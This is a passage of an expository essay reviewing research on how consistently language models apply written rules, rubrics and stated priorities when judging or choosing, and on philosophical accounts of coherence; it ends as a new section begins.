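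Current models can therefore store a simple preference, find it again and act on it. But the preference was a customer's, and only one sequence of purchases met the requirements, so the agent had no priorities of its own to record. In the other tasks, the notes held things like test results and design decisions. An agent that forgets a failed test will probably run into the same failure again, which may prompt it to check its notes. It gets no such prompt when it forgets its priorities, because it can still make a plausible choice without them.

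The simplest remedy is to have the system insert the rule into the prompt at every choice, so the model doesn't have to decide to look for it. But in all the failures below, the model already had the relevant text in its context.

### Reading what a criterion means

A model can read a criterion and still not respond to its meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote assessment criteria. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether an answer met each criterion. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. The classifier was right 80% to 88% of the time, with passes and fails weighted equally. This could be because the wording of a criterion sways the judge, or because some criteria are harder to meet.

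The researchers then had another model rewrite criteria to mean the opposite, and the judge assessed the same answers again. An answer that meets a criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa, but the verdict changed this way in only 16.8% of cases when the model Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama had.

The judge failed Gemma's answers on both the original criterion and its reversal in 82% of cases, and passed them on both in less than 1%. Some of these double failures may be correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the right dose" and its reversal, "gives a wrong dose". The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but a reversal can look right and still let an answer correctly fail both versions.

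Another test avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, so the judge did only a little better than guessing. But some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, which would make the judge look worse than it was.

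Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and current frontier models would probably do much better. The test is still useful because anyone can run it on a stored rule. If a model's rule for choosing jobs says "prefer higher pay", the user can change it to "prefer lower pay" and see whether the choices change. If the choices stay the same, something other than the rule's text is producing them. The test works best with a criterion that makes sense in both directions, because a model might have good reason to ignore an absurd one.

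### Numbering and layout

Other changes to a rule don't affect its meaning, so they should make no difference. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept a rubric's criteria the same but reversed its scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor instead of the other way around. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back to the original scale, so a 2 becomes a 4.

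Judges' scores also vary when the rubric stays the same, so the researchers ran the original rubric twice and used that agreement as a baseline. When scoring summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time on the repeat but only 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Gemma's scores therefore depended far more on the numbering, a difference that would be missed by comparing only the two judges' agreement after the reversal.

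The reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. GPT-5.4 had smaller drops than the older GPT-4o mini on all five benchmarks, but its agreement still fell by 15.5 points on the benchmark with a ten-point scale.

The effect of numbering also depended on the type of criterion. For every judge except GPT-5.4, numbering had the least effect on judgments of whether a summary was consistent with its source, and the most on judgments of its coherence or relevance. This may be because a judge can check consistency against the source but has to work out for itself what counts as coherent. If so, a model choosing between jobs should apply "higher salary" more reliably than "more meaningful work".

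The order of the score descriptions also matters. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) listed the five descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would then pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS 120B picked each position close to 20% of the time. No single order can therefore correct the bias for every model.

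When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

Instructions did little to reduce the judges' bias towards certain positions in the list of scores. Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and asking them to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by a third. Making the scale coarser or finer didn't reliably help. For five of the six judges, the bias was smallest with three or five scores and larger with two or nine. These results don't rule out the 100-point scale that reduced disagreements between scores and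 direct comparisons, because a 100-point scale needn't list a description for every score.

When scores are stored, none of these effects produces cycles, but the resulting order may not be the one the rule's wording supports. On one benchmark, GPT-4o mini ranked the same systems under the two numberings, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.29.

A model's choices become inconsistent again if the wording of its rule changes between them. The agents in the memory study revised their notes before each clearing. A model that revises its rule this way could reorder the criteria or renumber a scale without changing what the rule means. The system should therefore store the rule word for word and keep summaries of it out of later prompts.

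### From criterion scores to a verdict

A judge can understand every criterion and still reach a verdict that doesn't follow from its own assessments. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the relevant measure schematic adherence: the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its scores on the separate criteria can explain. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same response. The researchers looked for the weights that best predicted the verdicts:

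overall verdict = constant + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + … + *b*₅ × style + error

They also tried a more flexible formula, with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever formula fitted better. If a judge gives two comparisons the same five criterion scores but different verdicts, no formula can fit both, and the difference counts as unexplained.

The criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unexplained share was highest for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off, at 87% to 91%, so its criterion scores barely predicted which answer it would prefer overall.

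The judge may still have followed its instructions. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand, so they could legitimately use different weights for different questions, which a single formula would count as error. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which may have lowered the measured adherence of judges that ignored the required format. But a rule meant to make choices consistent needs trade-offs that stay the same from case to case, and these judges' verdicts did not come from such a rule, whether the judges were careless or flexible.

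The judges' scores also ranked the competing models similarly on different criteria, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of rankings. Better models may be better on every criterion, or a judge may form a general impression first and then score each criterion to match it. In the second case, a priority list would give nearly the same order whichever criterion came first, and would mostly repeat the general impression.

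A final ranking can hide how far a judge's verdicts depart from its rubric. The benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. After the conversion, the criteria explained almost 100% of the variation, although the judge's individual verdicts were no closer to its rubric than before.

### Long rules

A rule with many criteria also gives the model more to keep track of. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how this affects writing by having fifteen models write texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. Programs checked every constraint, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

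With one constraint, the models complied about 71% of the time. Each further constraint multiplied the average compliance rate per constraint by about 0.92, so with *k* constraints the rate was roughly 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1). This formula gives 41% for eight constraints, but the models met all eight in only 5.7% of texts. GPT-5.5, the best model, met every constraint at least half the time when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer.

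Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. At the average of 41% per constraint, the chance of meeting eight would be less than 0.1%, though the actual figure is probably higher because the average combines very strong and very weak models. Planning the text beforehand did not help. Correcting a finished text or making up to five attempts let the models handle only one or two more constraints.

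A model should apply a long priority list more reliably than these figures suggest. The constraints all had to hold at once, but a model using a priority list can stop at the first criterion that separates the options. If two options tie on each criterion a third of the time, as with three evenly spread grades, the first three criteria settle 96% of choices, and the model needs only 1.5 criteria on average. If it gets each comparison right 95% of the time, it will make no mistake in about 93% of choices. With a weighted rubric of ten criteria, the model has to make all ten assessments every time. At the same accuracy, it would get them all right only 60% of the time, although a small error in one of them often won't change the winner.

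Compliance also depends on the kind of task. In Vasileva's experiment, it fell fastest for constraints that a model had to track throughout the text, but fell little for simple yes-or-no decisions. Comparing two jobs on salary is more like a yes-or-no decision.

These advantages depend on the model stopping at the first criterion that separates the options, and this experiment didn't test whether it does. On TradeoffBench, models without reasoning often followed the majority of criteria even when told not to, so criteria further down a list might also sway them. Showing the model one criterion at a time would prevent that.

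### Objectives stated in the prompt

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a model's decisions follow a stated objective. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the models estimated the probability that the patient was ill. In some prompts, the researchers stated how serious each kind of mistake was.

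Suppose the penalty is 4 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, and the model's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill is 30%.

- Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- Ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.
- Deferring costs 0.5, so the model should defer.

With these costs, a model should diagnose the illness when the probability of illness is above 50% and rule it out when it is below 12.5%. The researchers inferred the costs that best explained each model's choices, allowing for some randomness, and compared them with the costs in the prompt. For example, a model that starts diagnosing at 50% acts as if deferring cost half as much as a false alarm.

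The models only partly adopted the stated objective. The implied costs usually moved toward the target, but some stopped short, some went past it, and a minority moved away from it. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed close to the target most often. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

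The wording of the deferral question may explain part of this. The question was whether the model could make a decision given the costs, and "No" counted as a deferral. A model might have interpreted this as a question about its confidence rather than about which option had the lowest cost.

The researchers also measured how often each choice was the best one given the model's own implied costs and probability estimate. This tests whether the model followed some objective, but not whether it followed the stated one.

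| Model | Patient description only | With the costs added | With the model's own probability added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 85.0% |

When the prompt stated the costs, about a quarter of choices did not fit even the objective that best described the model. Stating the probability helped much more, probably in part because a model without a stated probability has to assess the patient again when it decides, and this new assessment may not match the estimate it gave separately.

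But the added probability also changed how the models weighed deferring against making a mistake, when it should have changed only their beliefs. They deferred less, as if deferring had become worse relative to a mistake, although the prompt included no information about how bad either was. A model could apply a written rule inconsistently for the same reason if some prompts include precise figures and others don't.

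These decisions are closer to a model's own choices than essay grades are, because the model has to pick an action and weigh its consequences. But someone else still set the objective. This experiment can't show whether a model would more closely follow an objective it had written itself, or whether it would have stronger habits to overcome when choosing for itself.

### What reasoning fixes

Reasoning helps most when the prompt states both the inputs and the rule for combining them. It nearly eliminated violations of TradeoffBench's explicit rule about conflicting criteria. In the medical decisions, once GPT-5 had a probability to work with, it was perfectly consistent at the high reasoning setting and 87% consistent at the minimal setting.

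When the prompt gave the costs but not the probability, choices were 77% consistent at both reasoning settings. High reasoning brought the implied costs closer to the target but did not make individual choices fit those implied costs any better. Yamin and colleagues did not test a prompt with both the costs and the probability, which would show whether a reasoning model with all the information it needs can follow a stated objective exactly.

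Reasoning helps less when the judge has to assess the options as well as combine the results. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, turning reasoning on reduced the share of variation in verdicts that the criteria didn't explain from around 90% to 71%. For QwQ-32B, that share fell from 60% to 52%. These are older models, so the size of the improvement may be out of date.

More reasoning doesn't reliably remove layout effects either. When Xu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium, a measure of position bias in its scores for short stories fell from 151 to 43, but it rose to 58 at the high setting. A value above about 9.5 is unlikely to arise by chance. A model that prefers the last description on a list may use the extra reasoning to justify choosing it.

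### Leaving the calculation to code

Combining the assessments is a mechanical step, so ordinary code can do it instead of the model. The model grades each option on each criterion, the system stores the grades, and a short program applies the weights or goes down the priority list. The program uses the same trade-offs every time, never skips a criterion, and breaks ties consistently. With a fixed formula and stored grades, schematic adherence is 100% by construction.

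In the medical example, the model would only estimate the probability of illness, and the program would calculate the three expected costs. The prompt should leave out the costs, because they can influence the estimate. When the researchers repeated the same question without costs, Llama's estimates typically differed by about 10 percentage points. Adding costs to the prompt shifted them by about 22 points. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 9 and 11, so the costs had little effect. Similarly, a prompt for grading jobs should leave out how much each criterion counts, or the model may adjust the grades to get the result it already favours.

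Code can also reduce the effects of layout by requesting each grade several times with the descriptions in different orders and averaging the results. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For judges that benefited from ten orders, using three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings. Averaging scores from a normal and a reversed scale also raised accuracy in 17 of the 21 combinations that Kim and colleagues tested against known answers or human preferences.

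However, the program can't correct a bad grade or account for anything the criteria leave out. In Feuer and colleagues' study, some of the variation that the criteria didn't explain may have been sound judgment, such as rejecting an answer for a serious flaw that no criterion covered, and a fixed formula would lose that judgment.

One way to catch such cases is to ask the model separately which option it would choose, without showing it the program's answer. The program's answer still stands, since letting the model overrule it would bring back the shifting trade-offs. A person, or the model at a later review, can look at the disagreements. If they keep involving the same missing consideration, the rule needs another criterion. The revised rule should apply to every later choice, and the system should regrade the old options on the new criterion before comparing them with new ones.

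## Whether the rule a model writes states its own priorities

A model may follow its written rule perfectly even if the rule doesn't describe how it would choose without it. If its usual choices form a cycle, no consistent rule can describe them all. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C in 40% of its answers, B, C, A in 35% and C, A, B in 25%. It then chooses A over B 65% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 60%. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities, and even the most accurate one (A, B, C) matches only 60% of the model's choices.

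Any ranking that such a model writes down is therefore partly a new decision, even if it is worded as a description. The rest may summarize the model's choices accurately, or it may only sound plausible. To find out which, researchers compare the model's stated priorities with its revealed priorities. Its stated priorities are whatever it names as most important or as having decided its choice. Its revealed priorities are the weights on attributes that best predict its choices.

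### The attribute a model names

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, made this comparison with choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes graded low, medium or high, which for the drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice required a trade-off. Four models, each at two reasoning settings, picked an option and named the most important attribute for that choice.

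The researchers then fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 pairs, using several layouts and repeated answers:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + *w*₁ × (difference in efficacy) + … + *w*₄ × (difference in durability)

An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference in grades between the two options. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and adherence 0.6, and drug A is one grade better on efficacy, two grades better on adherence and worse on safety. Adherence contributes 1.2 and efficacy 1.0, so by the regression, adherence is the deciding attribute for this pair, even though efficacy has more weight. A model that named efficacy might have been answering the question of which attribute matters more in general.

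On 100 new pairs per theme, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Giving every attribute equal weight predicted only 69.2%, so the models did have fairly stable priorities. But the attribute a model named matched the one identified by the regression in only 61.0% of responses. The match rate was similar, at 61.3%, when the same model was asked in a separate conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

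The 61.0% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. When a model picks the option that the regression didn't predict, a mismatch is almost certain, because the attribute the model names and the one the regression identifies normally support opposite options. Leaving those responses out raises agreement to at most 76%. But random guessing would also score well, because an option often has only one or two attributes in its favour. If all grades were equally likely, a model that named one of its option's advantages at random would match the regression between 59% and 77% of the time, depending on how often it chose the option with more advantages. The named attribute may therefore add little to what a reader could work out from the choice alone.

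Many of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were close in size. The model and the regression disagreed on 42.0% of responses in the quarter where these contributions were closest, and on 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. More reasoning raised agreement in all three themes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. Agreement fell for Ministral 3 14B, but that comparison had to use two separately trained versions of the model.

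### Why the regression is only a reconstruction

The regression is an imperfect guide to the model's real rule, because it gets a fifth of the choices wrong and assumes that an attribute has the same weight in every pair. Freedman and Toni also fitted two more flexible formulas, which predicted choices about equally well (80.5% and 80.6%) but picked a different deciding attribute from the original in 4% and 7% of cases. Predicting choices well therefore doesn't show which attribute decided a particular choice. If a model switches between orderings, the fitted weights may be an average that it never uses, like the averaged moral rankings in Wasson and colleagues' study, which matched none of the individual sets.

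Changing the options is a more direct test. In 314 cases where the model and the regression had picked out different attributes, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the attribute picked out by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the one named by the model changed it in 36.0%. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, since answers to the same pair in different layouts or repeated runs agreed only 73% of the time. Still, the regression identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did.

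Naming an attribute after making a choice is also different from writing a rule beforehand. Researchers could use the same materials to test written rules directly. The model would write down its weights, and a program would apply them to new pairs. A rule that predicted fewer than 69% of the model's choices would describe the model less accurately than a rule that weights every attribute equally.

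### Answers that people expect

A model asked about its values may give the answer that people approve of. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard psychological questionnaire that measures ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models also chose among four actions, each representing a different value, in situations taken from 3,000 Reddit posts. The correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and how often it chose each value averaged only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants.

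On the questionnaire, the models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest and power, achievement and tradition lowest. This ranking could reflect either sincere values or a wish for approval, so the effect of wording is better evidence. Across five versions of the prompt, questionnaire scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices. A rule that a model writes in reply to "What do you value?" may therefore depend more on the phrasing of the request than its choices do.

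The low correlation doesn't prove that the questionnaire answers were wrong, because the choices may not reveal priorities either. All ten models chose values in almost identical proportions, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the human average was just as close. Perhaps the actions written for some values were better advice, so nearly everyone picked them.

A stated priority can also be sincere but too abstract to predict a choice. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who prioritised an attribute favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on text features meant to measure it. A model that writes the rule "prefer meaningful work" could have the same problem, since the phrase doesn't specify which features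 make a job meaningful.

### Two drafts of the same rule

If a model's written rule describes stable priorities, the model should write roughly the same rule twice. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a frontier language model received an invented public rule for accepting spacecraft parts, along with records showing where the rule was wrong, and stated a corrected version. In two calls with identical input, the model gave the same answer to every test question, but the two rules it stated gave different verdicts on 450 valid cases.

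The test set-up had 124,416 valid cases for each manufacturer, so the two drafts disagreed on less than 0.4% of them. A random sample of 60 cases would include no disagreements at least 80% of the time. This was a single comparison, and the model was inferring somebody else's rule from evidence. A rule about its own priorities could vary more between drafts, because there would be no records to constrain it.

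Rubrics for judging code raise the same problem. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at the software company Faros AI (2026) had a model explore a software project and write a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for assessing proposed changes. Two rubrics generated independently for the same task may test different requirements, so the researchers compare raw scores only within a single rubric. Across rubrics, they compare only how each one ranks the proposed changes.

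Storing one draft hides this variation from anyone who sees only the later choices. Suppose the model that follows three orders 40%, 35% and 25% of the time writes a rule recording whichever order it happens to follow while writing. That chance outcome will then determine every later choice instead of just one, so the model will look perfectly consistent. But two independent drafts would state different orders about two-thirds of the time.

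A user can find out how much the choices depend on the draft by asking the model for several drafts of the rule and applying each to the same test cases. Where the drafts disagree, the user needs to decide deliberately what the rule should say. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence than it seems that the rule states the model's own priorities, because a model could give the same socially expected answer every time.

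### Self-written and human rubrics

RubricBench is the most direct test of whether models find the right criteria, although the standard is human judgment and not the model's own priorities. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. They selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Human experts then wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Judges picked the better answer with no rubric, with one they wrote themselves, or with the human one:

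| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges were more accurate with human rubrics than with self-written ones, by 22 to 28 percentage points. With self-written rubrics, most judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Even with human rubrics, accuracy reached only around 85%, partly because judges sometimes let a good explanation outweigh a mandatory criterion.

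The self-written rubrics included between 26% and 54% of the criteria humans had listed, depending on which of five methods generated them, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. Under the human rubric, the answer had to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric was based on checking the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% was rewarded and one that asked for the rate was penalised.

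When GPT-4o mini used 32 self-written rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Repeatedly revising a single rubric made little difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per request. Drafting a rule several times can expose unstable criteria, but it won't supply a criterion that the model never generates.

The gap is this large partly because the researchers chose pairs in which surface features mislead, and because each human rubric combined the work of two annotators and a senior reviewer. A self-written rubric could also fail this test and still describe the model's own priorities accurately. The omissions are more likely to carry over to rules a model writes about its own choices. For example, a model that writes a rule for choosing jobs may list pay and interest but leave out whether the employer can pay.

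### Learning the criteria from choices

The most successful attempt to close the gap derives the rule from recorded preferences. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used more than 36,000 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. The system merged these criteria into a shared bank, learned a weight for each, and looked for pairs that the bank got wrong or barely got right. It drew the next round of criteria from those pairs and from plausible but inferior answers written to resemble the better ones.

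On RubricBench, with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, this method reached 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for self-written rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. Two other recent methods, RRD and Rubric-ARM, did worse than self-written rubrics with the same judge. The 82.8% may be somewhat too high, because some of RubricBench's pairs come from the dataset that supplied the training examples. The researchers removed overlapping texts, but the bank could still reflect that dataset's particular standards.

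The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Asking "What makes a good response?" instead of what separates two answers lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, and not focusing on hard pairs lowered it by 5.2. Giving the selected criteria equal weights lowered it by 18.5 points, to 64.3%, so most of the method's benefit came from how it weighed the criteria against each other.

The learned rubrics matched the accuracy of the human rubrics, but on 26.8% of the pairs, one led to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. Two rules can therefore predict choices equally well while often disagreeing, so a learned rule's accuracy doesn't show that it states the reasons behind the choices.

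To write a rule for its own choices this way, a model would first choose between many pairs of options without any rule, seeing each pair several times and in both orders. The model or a regression would then produce criteria and weights that fit most of the results. Writing from introspection takes less work and can cover options the model has never seen, but it relies on the self-reports that performed poorly above. People seem to have similar trouble. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants wrote instructions for one AI agent, and another agent worked from their past choices. Many couldn't tell which agent matched them better, and the share who delegated to the better one was not significantly above 50%. If models are no better at this, asking a model whether a draft rule sounds like its own view is a poor check.

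A rule that fits the record can still be wrong about new cases. In O'Hare's study, a model's proposed correction to the public rule fitted all 30 records the model had seen. Over the full range of cases, the corrected rule made 2,517 errors, while the uncorrected rule made 2,394. This was the only case O'Hare ran, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The obvious precaution is to keep some choices out of the record and test the rule on them.

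The held-back choices also provide a check that is independent of the rule-writing process. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns of circularity when the same source writes the rubric, applies it and provides the training signal. There is a similar circularity when a model writes a rule and then declares that the choices it makes under that rule are its real priorities. Choices the model made before the rule existed can avoid this problem, provided that they were stable enough to predict.

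### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their criteria when they meet actual cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied developers who were setting up automatic checks for language model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some criteria made sense only in relation to the outputs the developers had seen. The researchers compared this to teachers updating a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, and suggested that users might have to grade again whenever the outputs change.

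*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same tendency in language models, which adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, as domain experts and lay users also did. This could be learning, since an unexpected case can show that a criterion is missing, or overfitting, where the new criterion merely describes the latest output. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) adds that finding criteria in examples is not enough for scoring, because the criteria must also combine into rules that cover every input.

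Revising the rule can bring back the inconsistency that the rule was supposed to remove. In the earlier example of three jobs, the grades for pay, interest and security were 3, 2 and 1 for A; 2, 1 and 3 for B; and 1, 3 and 2 for C. Suppose a model starts with a priority list that puts pay first, and chooses A over B and then B over C. When it compares C with A, it responds to C's high grade for interest by moving interest to the top of the list, and chooses C. Each choice followed the rule in force at the time, but the three choices form a cycle. The model has changed its criteria from case to case, as it might have done without a rule, except that it has written down each change.

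The revision would be an improvement if the model also applied it to the earlier pairs. Putting interest first gives the order C, A, B, so the model has to give up its choice of B over C. Its current verdicts are then consistent again. If it keeps B over C and changes the rule once more to allow this, it is fitting the rule to choices that no ranking can fit. The system should therefore rerun old comparisons after every revision and show the model which verdicts have changed.

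Passing that check shows only that the new rule is consistent with itself. The reason for the change should also apply beyond the case that prompted it. "Check whether the employer can pay" corrects an omission and matters for any job, whereas "prefer C when the alternative is A" only records the verdict on one pair of options. If the rule is meant to describe the model's existing priorities, the revised version should predict held-back choices better than the old one. If the model has instead changed its mind, those choices are out of date, and the user should treat the revision as a new decision.

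Changing the order of the jobs would help to separate learning from drift. Two copies of the model could start with the same rule and revise it as they work through the same jobs, one in the original order and one in reverse. If the two final rules rank new jobs in nearly the same way, the original jobs probably justified the revisions. If the rules differ much more than those of two copies given the same order, each rule mostly reflects the jobs its copy saw last.

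## Whether following a written rule counts as coherence

A model that always obeys a stored priority list will never choose in a cycle, even if someone else wrote the list. Whether that makes the model coherent depends on whether the consistency has to be in the choices, in the model together with its notes, or in the model without them. The question doesn't matter to a user who only wants the same recommendation every time, but it does matter for predicting what the model will do when the rule is missing, is out of date or doesn't cover the case.

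### Coherence as a pattern in choices

On a behavioural view, coherence is a property of choices, so a reliable rule-follower is coherent. The standard mathematics of rational choice supports this. Frank Ramsey sketched a representation theorem in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and Leonard Savage proved one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome such that the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. The theorem applies however the agent arrives at its preferences, whether by calculating, following a habit or looking up the answer in a file.

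*Identifying Rule-Based Rationality* (Halevy and Mayraz, 2022) cites a similar result about checklists. Someone who goes down a list of properties, dropping the options that lack each one, makes the same choices as some utility maximiser. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether someone followed a checklist or maximised utility.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a comparable position on belief, which he calls superficialism. As Freedman and Toni summarise it, a system believes something if it reliably speaks and acts, or is disposed to speak and act, in the right pattern, whatever its internal design. They apply a modest version to language models. The choices in their experiment were regular enough to predict, so the models acted as if they had priorities, even though the reasons they gave often didn't match those priorities. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably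 picks the better-paid job prefers better-paid jobs, wherever it got the rule, just as many people have priorities they got from their parents or a professional code.

This view leaves open which choices count. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every possible action, including those nobody will ever offer, and superficialism refers to dispositions as well as behaviour. A model that obeys a rule while it is in view may be disposed to choose differently when the rule is absent.

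Halevy and Mayraz describe an investor who divides her money among several companies, one of which will pay out, each with an equal chance. When share prices are similar, she buys the same number of shares in every company, which guarantees her payout and looks like extreme caution. When prices differ widely, she buys only the cheapest shares, which maximises her average payout and looks like indifference to risk. Each set of choices fits a utility function, but the function that fits the first set predicts the second wrongly. Perfect consistency under a rule is therefore poor evidence about choices in other conditions.

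### The model and its notes as one agent

On the notebook view, the rule is part of the agent. The name comes from a case in "The Extended Mind" (1998) by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

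Clark and Chalmers count a written note as part of somebody's mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. A rule that a model wrote, and that the system inserts into the prompt at every choice, can meet all of these conditions. A rule doesn't meet them if it is in a file that the model might not open. The coding agents that saw only a file path after the system cleared their context were in that position.

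The best argument for the notebook view is that a language model never chooses without some text. Its weights determine how likely each continuation of a prompt is, so it makes no choice until someone supplies a question with a particular wording and order. Most deployed models also receive standing instructions from a developer. If some text is always needed, a permanent rule is as much a part of the agent as anything else in the prompt. The model without the rule is then a different agent whose choices are less stable.

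Anyone who edits the file therefore changes the agent's priorities. One model with two different files is two agents, and they can choose differently without being inconsistent.

The comparison with Otto is also weaker for preferences than for facts. Otto already wanted to see an exhibition and used his notebook only to look up where it was. A rule for choosing jobs would have to supply the preference as well as a way to act on it. If the model had no stable priorities before it wrote the rule, it had nothing that corresponds to Otto's wish to see the exhibition.

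### Priorities that persist without the text

On the persistence view, an agent is coherent only if it would keep the same priorities without the written rule. A loan officer who applies her bank's scoring table makes transitive decisions. If the bank changes the table overnight, her decisions the next day will still be transitive, but they will rank applicants differently. This wouldn't show that her preferences had changed, because her decisions on both days reflect the bank's priorities.

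To find out what the officer prefers, we would look at what she does when the table doesn't settle a case, whether she argues for changing it, and who she lends her own money to. We attribute preferences to people to explain and predict their behaviour in a range of situations. Freedman and Toni cite a similar standard for belief from Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), whose conditions include accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A stored rule can make a model's choices coherent without making them uniform across subjects or affecting anything else the model does.

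Under a strict version of this view, most people would not count as coherent. The academic with three job offers had no stable trade-off between prestige and salary, and many sensible people make lists because they would be inconsistent without them. A milder version requires only that an agent treat departures from its priorities as mistakes. Someone who breaks her diet and regrets it still has the priority she failed to act on.

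### Five ways to test a rule-follower

The three views have the same implications for a model that has its written rule in context and follows it. Their implications differ when the rule or the situation changes, so researchers can test the views by changing either one.

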